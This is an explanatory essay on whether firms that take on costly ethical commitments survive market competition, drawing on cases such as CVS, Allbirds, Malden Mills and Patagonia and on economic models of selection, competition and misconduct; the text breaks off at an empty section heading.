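# Do firms that bind themselves to costly ethical commitments survive market competition?

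## What it means for a firm to bind itself, and what counts as surviving

Companies sometimes take on costs that their competitors avoid. A pharmacy chain stops selling cigarettes, a clothing maker donates part of its sales revenue to environmental groups, and a mill owner keeps paying his workers after the mill burns down. Some AI developers have published conditions under which they will hold back a product. A firm makes a costly commitment when it publicly promises to act in a way that lowers its expected profit, at least in the short run. The old economic objection is that such promises cannot last, because rivals without the burden can charge less or invest more, and the firm will eventually either fail or break its promise.

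Firm survival means that the company stays in business, while commitment survival means that the commitment stays in force and people still follow it, whatever happens to the company. A company can prosper for decades after abandoning its promise, or go bankrupt while still keeping it. Anyone who cites a thriving company as proof that ethics is profitable should therefore check whether the company still does what it promised.

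In *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008) asked whether firms may sacrifice profits in the social interest, whether they can, whether they do, and whether they should. They concluded that American courts will hardly ever stop a firm from doing so, because judges defer to managers who can name some plausible long-run benefit. One Delaware court let Occidental Petroleum spend $120 million, nearly half a year's net profit, on an art museum named after its chief executive. They found little evidence that firms do sacrifice profits; most seem to choose good deeds that pay for themselves. They cautiously agreed that firms should sacrifice profits where regulation demands too little, but only as a complement to law.

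Survival is part of the "can" question, and their answer to it was mostly discouraging. They said that unless something shelters the firm from competition, its share price will fall and it will lose market share, and later it will perhaps be taken over or close. But their phrase "on a sustainable basis" covers both the firm's survival and the activity's. In one passage competition drives the firm out of business, and in another the managers do not continue the activity.

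### Four outcomes

CVS Health, the American pharmacy chain, has survived and kept its commitment not to sell tobacco. When it stopped selling tobacco in 2014, it gave up $2 billion in sales, according to Wahba (2019) in *Why Can’t Drugstores Quit Cigarettes?*, while its rivals Walgreens and Rite Aid continued to sell it. A decade later, in *Ten years ago, we left tobacco behind*, CVS said it was still the only national drugstore chain that didn't sell tobacco.

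Allbirds, a maker of wool shoes, survived but dropped its ethical commitment. It was a public benefit corporation (PBC), a US for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Its stated benefit was environmental conservation, and in June 2026 its shareholders voted to remove that purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*, reports that the company, which went public in 2021 at a valuation of $4.1 billion, now has a new name and plans to sell computing power for AI. It survives in a rather thin sense, since it had been losing money on shoes and only its stock-market listing continues, now with a different business.

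Malden Mills, a Massachusetts textile maker, failed after keeping its word. When fire destroyed most of the mill in December 1995, its owner, Aaron Feuerstein, promised to rebuild and went on paying 1,400 employees for months, according to WGBH's obituary of him (2021). When he was close to ninety, he told a reporter that he would do it again. The mill reopened in 1997, but by the end of 2001 the company was in bankruptcy. The Christian Science Monitor's *At Malden Mills, one good turn deserves another* (2001) reported that insurance had covered only three-quarters of the $400 million cost of rebuilding. After another bankruptcy in 2007, a private equity firm bought the business and closed the mill. The wages were only part of the reason for the failure, although people often say that Feuerstein's generosity to his workers ruined him, and the Portland Press Herald suggested that it may have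 lost him control of the company. Rebuilding left a gap of about $100 million, and Skiing History's *Aaron Feuerstein* adds that the two years of construction opened the fleece market to competitors.

The remaining possibility is a sale to a new owner, who decides whether to keep the commitment. While Allbirds turned to computing, a buyer agreed to pay $39 million for its name, designs and stock of shoes. Allbirds' *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that put the deal to shareholders, lists what the buyer took on: certain unpaid bills and other current liabilities, and some costs of transferring the brand. The environmental purpose was a clause in the seller's charter and did not pass to the buyer.

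Publicly traded companies most often disappear through a merger or acquisition. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of exits, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for 8%. Another 43% were classed as "other" or "unlisted", which may hide some failures, but the gap is still wide. A promise that holds only while the current owners keep their shares therefore has no protection against a merger or acquisition.

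### Who can release the firm

A promise binds a firm to the extent that anyone who wants to break it needs someone else's consent. The table lists arrangements roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Way of binding | Who can release the firm |
|---|---|
| Public statement | Its own managers, at any time |
| Certificate from a private body | Its managers, by letting the certificate lapse |
| Clause in the company's charter | Its shareholders, by a vote |
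| Contract | The other party, often for a price |
| Ownership by a body that cannot sell | The trustees or foundation board, within the terms that govern them |
| Industry code with penalties | The other members together; a firm that breaks away alone pays the penalty |
| Law | The legislature |

CVS has only stated that it will not sell cigarettes. Its managers could start selling them again next month, though they would have to answer to customers and the press. Certification adds an outside examiner. The nonprofit B Lab, for example, has certified the outdoor-clothing company Patagonia as a B Corp, but the certificate is privately issued and a company can choose not to renew it.

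How firmly a charter clause binds a firm depends heavily on who holds the votes, as Allbirds shows. To stop being a public benefit corporation, the company needed approval from the holders of two-thirds of its total voting power. Some of its directors and their affiliated entities held about 72.6%, because their class of shares carried ten votes each. The founders and other insiders had signed agreements to vote for the board's proposals, and those agreements alone covered 71.4% of the votes, so the result was certain before the meeting opened. Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026) records 26,898,660 votes for removing the clause and 28,038 against. The two-thirds rule could have stopped a bare majority of shareholders from dropping the purpose, but it could not stop the founders. The people whom a public benefit is meant to help cannot sue to enforce it either, since Delaware law reserves such suits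 for shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

When a firm binds itself by contract, the other party can release it, and may have its own reasons to do so. In December 2001, while Malden Mills was in bankruptcy, 900 union workers gave up their paid personal days for the coming year, which saved the company $500,000, and accepted a pay freeze.

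Patagonia went further than any of these. Its *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022) announced that the founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family had transferred all their shares to two new bodies. The Patagonia Purpose Trust holds all the voting shares, which make up 2% of the total. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit, holds the other 98%, which carry no votes, and receives whatever profit the business does not reinvest. *There were no good options, so we created our own* (Mellor, 2022) reports that Chouinard considered selling the company and giving the money away, but could not be sure that a new owner would keep its values. Board appointments and charter changes now need the trust's approval.

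Patagonia's ownership structure is an attempt at a lock, a legal or ownership arrangement that stops the present managers or shareholders from dropping a commitment on their own. It shuts out impatient investors and takeover bidders. It does less to restrain the family, who guide the trust and elect the board through it; Fortune (2022) remarked that the Chouinards had given away the profits and kept control. While the family keeps that control, the commitment is about as strong as the family's resolve. The harder test will come when the trustees are people who never knew the founder.

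Industry codes and laws are the only arrangements here that also bind a firm's rivals. A cost is much less of a handicap if every competitor bears it. But the penalties matter. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, begun in 1989, set principles and codes of practice for its members, and Reinhardt and colleagues judged it largely ineffective because it gave firms no strong incentive to comply. A code of that kind belongs near the top of the table, beside the public statement. A firm cannot pass laws, but it can press for rules that it already meets. Some firms exceed current standards so that they can do this, expecting a stricter rule to hurt slower competitors more.

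### Measuring survival

Suppose 100 firms make the same pledge and ten of them close within a year. The hazard is the chance that a firm or commitment that has survived to the start of a period ends during it, so in the first year it is 10 in 100, or 10%. If ten more firms close in the second year, the hazard rises to 10 in 90, or about 11%, because fewer firms were left at the start of that year. At a steady hazard of 10%, nine firms would close in the second year and about eight in the third, and about 35 would remain after ten years. In continuous time, with a constant hazard λ, the share surviving after *t* years is e^(−λt), and half the group is gone after (ln 2)/λ years.

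Real companies come close to this simple curve. Daepp and colleagues found that the hazard for listed firms hardly changes with age and that half of them disappear within about a decade. In one estimate, they divided the number of exits by the total years of observation across all firms, which gave 0.058 a year, or a half-life of about twelve years. When they used only firms whose whole lives fell inside the study, the half-life dropped to seven years, because this excluded the 6,873 firms still alive at the end. By that standard, a listed company with a costly commitment that reaches its tenth anniversary has done about as well as an ordinary listed company.

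The rate at which firms abandon their promises should be measured separately from the rate at which they close. Suppose that, of 100 pledged firms, 5% of those still in business close each year and 10% of the surviving promises lapse. After ten years about 60 firms are still trading, but only 21 of them still keep the pledge. Someone who counted only companies would report a success that a count of promises would not support. Even the figure of 21 may be too high, because the calculation treats the two rates as unrelated, and a struggling firm may stay open by dropping its promise.

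Even good counts can mislead. If pledged firms outlived the rest, the pledge might have helped them, or perhaps only comfortable firms could afford to make it. The second explanation is a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who joins them rather than by what membership does. Nilsson and Robinson (2017), in *What is the Business of Business?*, stress how hard it is to tell whether doing good makes firms successful or success allows them to do good. According to a summary by Reinhardt and colleagues, Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh reviewed 167 studies and found a positive link between responsible practices and financial performance in 27% of the analyses, no significant link in 58% and a negative one in 2%. The reviewers thought there was stronger evidence that profit leads to good works than that good works lead to profit. Selection might also make a useful code look harmful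 in a raw comparison, because firms with poor environmental records are more likely to join industry programmes. If a whole industry signs up at once, no comparison group remains.

Another error is to study only surviving companies. *On the Mortality of Companies* compares the original 1984 membership of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock exchange, with its membership in 2021. Fifty-three of the original companies were gone, some through bankruptcy and others through takeover. A researcher who looked for what makes companies last by studying only the 2021 list would miss them. Admiring accounts of principled business are especially prone to this error. Patagonia, in business since 1973, attracts profiles, but a clothing firm that made the same promises and closed in its third year would have left little to write about. Dropped promises are also easy to miss,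 since few companies advertise them.

Finally, some commitments cost nothing, so their survival is not evidence that costly ones last. Hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels present it as care for the environment, but Nilsson and Robinson point out that it also cuts the laundry bill, so no competitor can gain by refusing to do it. CVS's case is less clear-cut. It did lose $2 billion in sales, but that was about 1.4% of its 2014 revenue of $139.4 billion. Sustainable Brands' *CVS Health Hits Record Sales After Knocking Out Tobacco* reported that revenue in the last quarter of that year, after CVS had stopped selling cigarettes, was 12.9% higher than a year before, largely because of its pharmacy services business. Wahba also noted that cigarette sales were already shrinking, which would have been reason enough to stop selling them. CVS's decade without tobacco is good evidence that a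 very large retailer can bear a loss of that size, but poor evidence that a firm could bear a promise that takes a tenth of its revenue.

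## How competition presses on a firm that accepts higher costs

The idea that rivals will undercut a scrupulous firm until it closes or gives way rests on an analogy with natural selection. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, worked out the analogy for firms in general. He doubted that managers could know how to maximise profit when nobody can foresee the results of a decision, and argued that economists need not assume they could. In his account, firms that lose money disappear, so the survivors are eventually those whose habits happened to suit the conditions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict which travellers will keep going.

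Alchian argued that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, which may be well below the largest possible one, and has to do better only than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. If he is right, a firm that accepts extra costs can last as long as it still makes a profit. Other economists thought survival required more. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of this literature, quotes Milton Friedman's 1953 claim that natural selection helps to validate the assumption that firms maximise profits. It also quotes Stephen Enke, who wrote in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that have almost or completely optimised their position will last, though he made an exception for isolated monopolies. If Enke is right, any avoidable cost will eventually drive a firm out of a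 competitive market.

### The same handicap with and without a margin

In a hypothetical town, many dye works do identical work. Dyeing a tonne of cloth costs each of them $100, and competition has pushed the price down to $100. One of them has promised to clean its waste water, which raises its cost by 3%, to $103. If it charges $103 it has no customers, and if it charges $100 it loses $3 on every tonne. At a million tonnes a year it loses $3 million, so a reserve of $15 million runs out after five years and the firm closes, however well it is run otherwise.

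The one way out is for the owners to accept a lower return. Economists normally count the return that investors require as a cost. Suppose that $4 million of the works' $100 million in annual costs is an 8% return on $50 million of capital. If the owners accept $1 million instead, a return of 2%, the works can clean its water and still pay everyone else. It then stays open as long as its owners accept 2% and it doesn't need money from investors who require more.

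Now suppose there are only two dye works and the price leaves both a comfortable margin. The ordinary one earns $10 a year on every $100 of capital. The clean one earns $7, because its promise costs $3. Each starts with $100 million of capital and half the market, and each reinvests all its profit, so the ordinary one grows by 10% a year and the clean one by 7%.

| Years | Clean works' capital | Rival's capital | Clean works' share |
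|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 50% |
| 10 | $197 million | $259 million | 43% |
| 20 | $387 million | $673 million | 36.5% |
| 40 | $1,497 million | $4,526 million | 25% |

After twenty years the clean works has lost more than a quarter of its market share but has nearly quadrupled in size. It makes a profit every year, so it passes Alchian's test. More generally, if the rival earns a rate *m* on its capital and the promise costs *h*, the clean firm makes money as long as *m* is greater than *h*. Starting from half the market, its share after *t* years is 1 / (1 + ((1 + *m*) / (1 + *m* − *h*))^*t*). The promise costs the same in the town of many dye works, but the margin that has to cover it and the time before the loss becomes serious are different.

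At the rate Daepp and colleagues estimated for listed companies, about nine in ten firms of any kind would disappear within forty years, many through mergers. A slow loss of market share may therefore matter less to a firm that accepts higher costs than the chance of being bought.

The weak point of this arithmetic is that it assumes a fixed price. According to Blume and Easley, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter made the same assumption when they modelled firms that grow out of retained earnings, and found that profit maximisers eventually dominate. If the growth of the two dye works pushes prices down until the rival earns only 3%, the clean works stops growing, and if prices fall any further it loses money while its rival still makes some. New entrants would speed up the fall in prices. Fleurbaey and Ponthière (2022), in *The stakeholder corporation and social welfare*, modelled "responsible"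 firms, which pursue the combined benefit of their customers, workers and other suppliers. They specified conditions under which free entry leaves only profit maximisers in the market, even though society would be better off if all the entrants were responsible firms. Responsible firms can remain viable if some customers will pay for their ethical preferences.

Selection is also less reliable than Friedman's remark suggests. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that once prices respond to who holds the capital, selection need not settle down, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. They also describe Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's finding that the policy with the best odds of long-run survival differs from the one that maximises expected profit. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, and a long enough run of losses will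 exhaust it. A restrained firm that keeps more cash could outlive a greedier one, but because of its cash rather than its restraint.

Alchian also thought luck played a large part in which firms survive. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing their first game. A business that has kept a costly promise for a century may have survived by the same kind of luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many other businesses started out with such a promise.

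### Why owners give way before the firm fails

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, examined how competition affects an owner's willingness to keep an ethical commitment. He assumed that owners value ethical conduct and that it is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as their income rises. Suppose the owner of a shoe factory earns $200,000 a year and gladly gives up $30,000 of it to avoid hiring children. Some of his competitors cut their costs by hiring children and then lower their prices. He has to match them, and his income falls to $60,000. Avoiding child labor would now cost him half his income. He may decide that he can no longer afford it, even though he is no greedier than before.

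In the harsher form of Shleifer's argument, competitors must also hire children or go out of business, as in the earlier example of the town with many dye works. In the milder form, the factory stays open but the owner gives up the commitment. The milder form is probably more common, since it requires only a fall in profits, and bankruptcy counts miss it.

Competition works against ethical firms only if misconduct lowers costs. Shleifer illustrates this with two kinds of bribe. A trader who bribes a customs officer to charge less than the proper tariff lowers his costs, which puts competitors who refuse to bribe at a disadvantage, and neither he nor the officer has a reason to report it. A trader who has to bribe an official for a permit he was already entitled to faces higher costs and has good reason to complain. Competition among traders therefore spreads only the first kind of bribe,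 though Shleifer adds that when officials have to buy their posts, competition for those posts encourages both.

He was sceptical of the usual remedies. Protest can work on a company like Nike, whose brand earns more profit than it needs to survive, and appeals to conscience can slow the commercialisation of the richest universities. These methods rarely work on a subcontractor with no profit to spare. He also doubted that public opinion would eventually reward decent firms, because a subcontractor that waits for shoppers to prefer shoes made without child labour will go out of business first. Regulation often fails too where the state is weak.

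Nevertheless, Shleifer concluded that competition is probably good for ethics in the long run. It drives innovation and growth, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as private buyers and through law enforcement. Citing Benjamin Friedman, he added that people's views of what is ethical also tend to become less tribal as they grow richer. This may well be right about countries, but it offers little to the factory owner who has to pay this year's bills. The growth takes decades and benefits everyone, including the firms that hired children. If Shleifer is right on both counts, a society can end up with higher standards after most of the firms that held them early have given them up.

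### "If I don't, someone else will"

A manager under this kind of pressure can excuse misconduct by arguing that a competitor will take any business the firm turns down, so refusing would cost money and prevent nothing. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, call this the replacement logic. They find it among arms exporters who sell to dictators, doctors who overprescribe opioids, and farmers who say that without cages the country would import meat produced more cruelly. The argument applies only when the supplier cares about something besides profit and judges actions by their consequences, and when customers gain from the misconduct.

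The excuse that competitors would do the harm anyway is sometimes true. If a firm refuses to sell 100 units of something harmful and its competitors supply 90 of them, the refusal prevents only 10. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) in which participants could take €10 or give it up to save the life of a surplus laboratory mouse. Many more took the money when a mouse would live only if all eight members of a group gave up their €10 than when one person's choice decided the outcome. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) found the excuse less common where there was a strong social norm against the act.

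The excuse can also be true for each firm but false for all of them together. Dewatripont and Tirole's fixed-price case can be illustrated with two clinics that together earn $10 million a year, where patients all go to whichever clinic prescribes more freely. If both are strict, each earns $5 million. A clinic that relaxes its standards takes the other's $5 million but exposes every patient in town to the laxer practice, so its owner will stay strict if avoiding that harm matters more to them than $5 million. But if the other clinic is already lax, staying strict means losing $5 million and protecting nobody, since all the patients have left. If both owners care that much about the harm, their clinics can therefore both stay strict or both stay lax, and the lax outcome remains possible however much they dislike it.

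It would seem to follow that fiercer competition makes everyone behave worse. The main result of Dewatripont and Tirole's paper is that, under fairly general conditions, it doesn't. They assume that:

- a supplier minds the harm it does in proportion to how much it sells;
- it can adjust its price freely;
- the cost of behaving better also rises in proportion to output.

Suppose an egg farmer can keep his hens out of cages for an extra 10 cents a box. His customers don't care either way, but he values the better treatment at 12 cents a box. If he sells a million boxes, he pays $100,000 for something worth $120,000 to him. If competition halves his sales, he pays $50,000 for something worth $60,000. His decision is the same in both cases because the cost and the benefit fall in proportion to his sales.

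In the model the supplier chooses a level of ethical conduct *a*. Each unit costs *c*(*a*) to make and does an amount of social good *W*(*a*), to which the supplier gives a weight *α*. Customers may prefer laxer conduct, and *φ*(*a*) is the amount of money that would compensate them for a stricter supplier. Suppose the supplier behaves slightly better and lowers its price just enough to keep its customers. Sales don't change. Each unit has become dearer by *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*), the extra cost plus the price cut, and brings the supplier extra satisfaction of *αW*′(*a*). The best choice is where these are equal:

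*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*)

The equation includes neither the number of customers nor their readiness to switch, so the strength of competition has no effect on conduct. When competition is stronger, a strict supplier loses more customers at any given price, but each customer is also less profitable, so the supplier has less to gain by behaving badly to keep them. Under these assumptions, the two effects cancel exactly.

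Shleifer reached a different answer largely because of how he described the owner. His shoemaker gives up income to act ethically, and gives up less when he is poorer. Dewatripont and Tirole's farmer puts the same money value on each box however poor he is. Real owners are probably somewhere between the two, and closer to Shleifer's shoemaker when profits are so low that the household budget is at stake. The effect of competition also depends on the supplier's moral outlook, and can go either way if he cares about the act itself and not about how many people it affects. His scruple stays the same, but the temptation grows when sales per firm rise and shrinks when new entrants divide up the market. A supplier who follows Kant and acts as if everyone will copy him behaves well whatever his rivals do.

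### The firms the result does not protect

The egg farmer was safe as long as the price covered his costs. If all the farmers share his feelings, they all have the higher cost and the price settles at or above it. Suppose instead that the others don't care, that a box costs them $2.00, and that competition has brought the price down to $2.02. A box from uncaged hens costs our farmer $2.10, so he loses 8 cents on each one. He would accept that loss because keeping the hens uncaged is worth 12 cents a box to him, but he can't keep paying his suppliers while he loses money on every box.

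Dewatripont and Tirole make an exception to their result for highly ethical suppliers and nonprofits, which may be unable to cut their prices because they are already just breaking even. Where customers prefer laxer conduct, intense competition pushes every supplier towards the standard of the least ethical profit-seeking one. In their model, nonprofits all behave as well as possible when they have the market to themselves, but under intense competition a single profit-seeking entrant brings them down close to its level. Suppliers still keep to the ethical standards that workers, investors and customers are willing to pay for, and give up only what their own scruples would add beyond those of the least scrupulous competitor.

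A firm with a costly commitment is, almost by definition, unlike its rivals. It has accepted a cost that they avoid, so it can't rely on the market price to cover that cost. Dewatripont and Tirole's reassuring result concerns the average morality of markets, and it holds best where competitors are alike. For a firm that differs, it holds while competition is mild enough, or the difference in standards small enough, to leave a margin. In their model, the nonprofits adapt by lowering their standards. A firm that has locked in its commitment can't do that, so if the pressure grows strong enough, it will have to shrink, find someone to cover the loss, or close.

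Dewatripont and Tirole found that less ethical firms have larger market shares when prices are fixed. When prices can change and every firm is above break-even, the result depends on how ethical a firm's competitors are. An ethical supplier with many unscrupulous competitors has a moral reason to take customers from them, so it cuts its price and may end up with the larger share. It earns less on each sale, though, and is safe only while it still has a profit margin.

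They advise leaving competition policy alone, looking at how firms are governed and paid, and shielding nonprofits from intense competition with profit-seeking firms. This is sensible for a government designing a hospital market, but a company that has bound itself voluntarily usually can't choose its competitors.

### Which markets sustain misconduct

Two British financial scandals show why nobody should expect a simple relation between the number of competitors in a market and their honesty. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, points out that 6,619 firms were active in the market for payment protection insurance in 2008, and that mis-selling those policies cost the industry tens of billions of pounds. Only 7 to 18 banks set LIBOR, the interest rate at the centre of the other scandal.

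In Thanassoulis's explanation, a new competitor can narrow or widen firms' profit margins, depending on the market. In a mass market, where customers see little difference between products, firms cut prices to win customers back. In a niche market, they may raise prices because their remaining customers particularly like the product. For example, hundreds of American banks issued credit cards, yet interest rates stayed far above the banks' cost of funds.

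Misconduct puts a firm's profits at risk, because getting caught can lead to a fine or to lost business and jobs. A firm with thinner margins has less to lose, so misconduct rises when entry narrows margins and falls when entry widens them. Thanassoulis derives this for dilemmas that people reason through coolly, weighing harm against gain, and he suggests that mis-selling is usually one of them.

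Other acts, perhaps including helping to launder money, provoke immediate revulsion even on a small scale. A small firm in a crowded market can't earn enough from such an act to outweigh the revulsion, so crowded markets stay clean. A market with a handful of competitors may be clean or thoroughly corrupt, and either state can sustain itself. A concentrated mass market stays clean, but misconduct can take hold in a concentrated niche market.

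Thanassoulis writes about wrongdoing, which carries penalties, whereas many costly commitments go beyond what the law demands. His argument about margins still applies to a firm whose customers or staff would punish a broken promise, since a profitable firm has more to lose. He also argues that professional training in ethics can turn a calculation into an instinctive response, which gives some reason to phrase a commitment as a flat rule. He thinks this training helps most in mass markets with many small firms, such as independent financial advice, but warns that in markets with a few large competitors it could make matters worse by allowing the corrupt outcome.

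### Garages, tariffs and the laboratory

The best evidence that competition can corrupt firms comes from car inspections in New York State. Private garages there carry out emissions tests, and drivers whose cars should fail usually want them to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages. Each additional competitor nearby raised a garage's pass rate, up to about the sixth. Garages with many competitors were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages, which had few regular customers and poor odds of survival, responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

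Cars in areas with more competition might pass more often because they are cleaner. Bennett and colleagues tested this using a change in the testing rules. From 2004, the state tested cars of model year 1996 and later through their onboard computers. Older cars still had a tailpipe test, which mechanics can manipulate, for example by testing a different car. Competition raised leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to fake, which is hard to explain by cleaner cars alone.

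The garages closely fit Dewatripont and Tirole's exception for fixed prices. The customer wants the misconduct, and because the garage can't compete on the price of a test, leniency is one of the few things it can offer. In return, the garage gets future repair work, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. A strict garage could not offset its strictness with a discount, the way the egg farmer or a strict doctor in a free market might.

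The evidence on carmakers fits the basic model less well. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared cars' actual emissions with the strictness of the standards and the intensity of competition, measured by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers. Carmakers cheated more where competition was fiercer. Under the basic model, competition should have made little difference because carmakers can change their prices. One possible explanation is that carmakers differed in their scruples and the stricter ones followed the laxer ones. Shleifer's account, in which thinner profits weaken a firm's resolve, fits the finding without assuming such differences.

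*Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Flammer, 2015) found that American manufacturers exposed to cheaper foreign goods by tariff cuts improved more on an index of good practice than similar firms that were not. The study used 34 large cuts in import tariffs from 1992 onwards, each at least three times the usual yearly change in its industry. On average, they halved the tariff, from 2.6% to 1.3%. Flammer matched 254 affected firms with 254 unaffected ones of similar size, profitability, debt and previous social record, and compared their scores in the three years before and after each cut. The affected firms gained 0.3 to 0.4 more points than the others, or about 18–23% of the starting average of 1.75. Most of this gain took two years to appear.

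Flammer interprets the increase as an attempt by firms that can't beat imports on price to stand out in other ways. The details support her, since the increase was larger in industries that sell directly to consumers, and firms concentrated on customers and employees rather than on the environment or society at large. But this is evidence about responsible practices that are profitable. She quotes the head of General Electric saying that its environmental programme was a business decision from the first day. Her index counted good practices but left out the bad ones that the same raters recorded. Firms also had to be in the data both before and after the tariff cut, so her sample left out any that closed at once. Friedman objected to spending that lowers profits, and a firm could have cut all such spending and still gained points on her index for a popular scheme.

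Consistent with Flammer's study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* reports that competition deters wrongdoing, and that firms implicated in it later did worse in their markets only if they faced competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. This is plausible where customers learn of the wrong and dislike it, because they can take their business elsewhere, though New York drivers used the same freedom to find lenient garages.

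Dewatripont and Tirole summarise a laboratory experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) in which sellers set a price and chose between a clean product that cost more to make and a cheap one that harmed people outside the market. More competition did not reduce the concern that participants showed for outsiders, whereas replacement reasoning alone implies that only the cheap product should have survived. The result agrees with the theory, because sellers could adjust their prices as well as choose a product, and buyers could favour the clean one. The experiment provides little evidence about slow attrition, because no laboratory session lasts long enough for a difference in growth like that between the two dye works to matter.

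The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different customers and costs. Drivers wanted leniency, while many of Flammer's consumers wanted responsible firms and some would presumably pay a little more for them. Prices were fixed for the garages but not for the laboratory sellers. Most of these studies measured conduct among firms still trading, so they can't show how many firms closed because of a costly promise.

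Nonprofit hospitals are closer to a firm that has bound itself, since they have given up the right to distribute profits and often compete with hospitals that haven't. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a study by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock (2005), which found that as competition from for-profit hospitals increased, nonprofit hospitals gave more weight to financial results in deciding what to pay their managers and when to replace them. The hospitals remained nonprofits, but donors noticed the change in priorities and gave less.

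## Who pays for restraint: customers, employees and investors

Before they gave less, donors to nonprofit hospitals were in effect paying for the hospitals' restraint. A company has no donors, but its customers can pay more, its staff can work for less and its investors can accept a lower return. If together they cover the cost of a commitment, competition need not force the firm to close or abandon the commitment.

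The economist Robert Frank argued in *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?* (1996) that such firms can survive. Milton Friedman had held that managers with social goals spend other people's money and leave their firms with higher costs than their rivals. Frank replied that responsible firms are better than opportunistic ones at solving commitment problems, in which two parties would both gain from a deal but one stays away because the other could later profit by cheating.

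Frank applied this to customers, employees and other firms. Customers often can't judge a product before they buy it, but a firm can reassure them with a guarantee or a reputation for quality. An employee might spend two years learning to run a machine that no other company uses, but only if she trusts the firm not to cut her pay afterwards. A supplier might build a plant next door to its main customer if it trusts that customer not to force the price down once the plant is built. The trusted firm gets business, skill or investment that a less trusted rival has to pay more for or do without.

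Frank also thought many people have developed a taste for dealing with responsible firms, even when they know their own purchases are too small to change anything. This taste is a different reason to pay from trust, because a machinist who trusts her employer is protecting her own wages, while a shopper who pays extra to keep a distant river clean gets only the satisfaction of having done so.

Güth and Kliemt, in *Rational Choice Modeling of Sustainable Corporate Social Responsibility*, took up Frank's related question of whether a purely self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. In their example, two people want to swap apples for bananas, but the apples ripen first, so their owner has to deliver first. A completed swap is worth 1 to each of them, and no swap is worth 0. If the banana owner takes the apples and keeps her bananas, she gets 2 and the apple owner loses 1. He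 won't deliver to someone he expects to cheat, so both end up with 0. If he can see that she would never cheat, he delivers and both get 1, so she is better off without the option to cheat.

This works only if he can tell whether the banana owner is honest. If he can't, he will deliver whenever he thinks more than half of banana owners are honest. But then cheats earn 2 while honest traders earn 1, so cheats multiply until the trade stops. In Güth and Kliemt's model, honest traders last only if others can detect them reliably and cheaply. Even then they never take over, because when nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking and cheats do well again. If honest traders are too rare at the start, nobody bothers to look for them and they die out. Güth and Kliemt suggest that companies may have an advantage over individuals, since outsiders can inspect a company's internal rules more easily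 than a person's conscience.

### The survival condition

A firm can afford its restraint if what it gains from customers, staff and investors, together with any profit it earns from market power, at least covers the cost. With every item in dollars a year:

*P* + *W* + *K* + *M* ≥ *H*

*P* is the extra that customers pay, *W* is the saving on wages, *K* is the saving on capital, *M* is the profit from market power and *H* is the cost of the restraint. If other firms' trust saves the firm money, for instance on lawyers and inspections, that saving also belongs on the left side.

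The clean dye works in the town with many competitors, which treats a million tonnes of cloth a year, might find its missing $3 million like this:

| Source | Assumption | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price premium (*P*) | Buyers of 200,000 tonnes pay $5 a tonne extra | $1.0 million |
| Wage saving (*W*) | Staff accept 2% less on a payroll of $30 million | $0.6 million |
| Cheaper capital (*K*) | Investors accept 6% instead of 8% on $50 million | $1.0 million |
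| Market power (*M*) | Its location lets it charge everyone 50 cents a tonne more | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $3.1 million |

The works survives with a surplus of $100,000 a year. If half of the buyers who pay the premium stop paying it, the works loses $400,000 a year instead.

Unlike the other three items, the market power that comes from the firm's location doesn't depend on keeping the promise. Suppose a new owner who cares only about profit buys the firm and stops cleaning the water. He saves $3 million a year and loses the $2.6 million that customers, staff and investors were contributing, but keeps the $500,000 that the location brings in. Breaking the promise earns him an extra $400,000 a year. The firm can survive if all four items together cover the cost of cleaning, but such an owner will keep the promise only if the contributions from customers, staff and investors alone cover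 it.

Customers alone may sometimes be enough to pay for a firm's restraint. In their research review, *Economic Perspectives on Corporate Social Responsibility*, Kitzmueller and Shimshack (2012) describe a model of a competitive market by Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak. In the model, some firms behave responsibly and charge more to customers who care, while others charge less and sell to customers who don't. Competition holds the premium down to the cost of behaving well, so both kinds of firm earn the same profit and neither drives the other out. This result requires enough customers who care and can tell the two kinds of firm apart.

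### Customers

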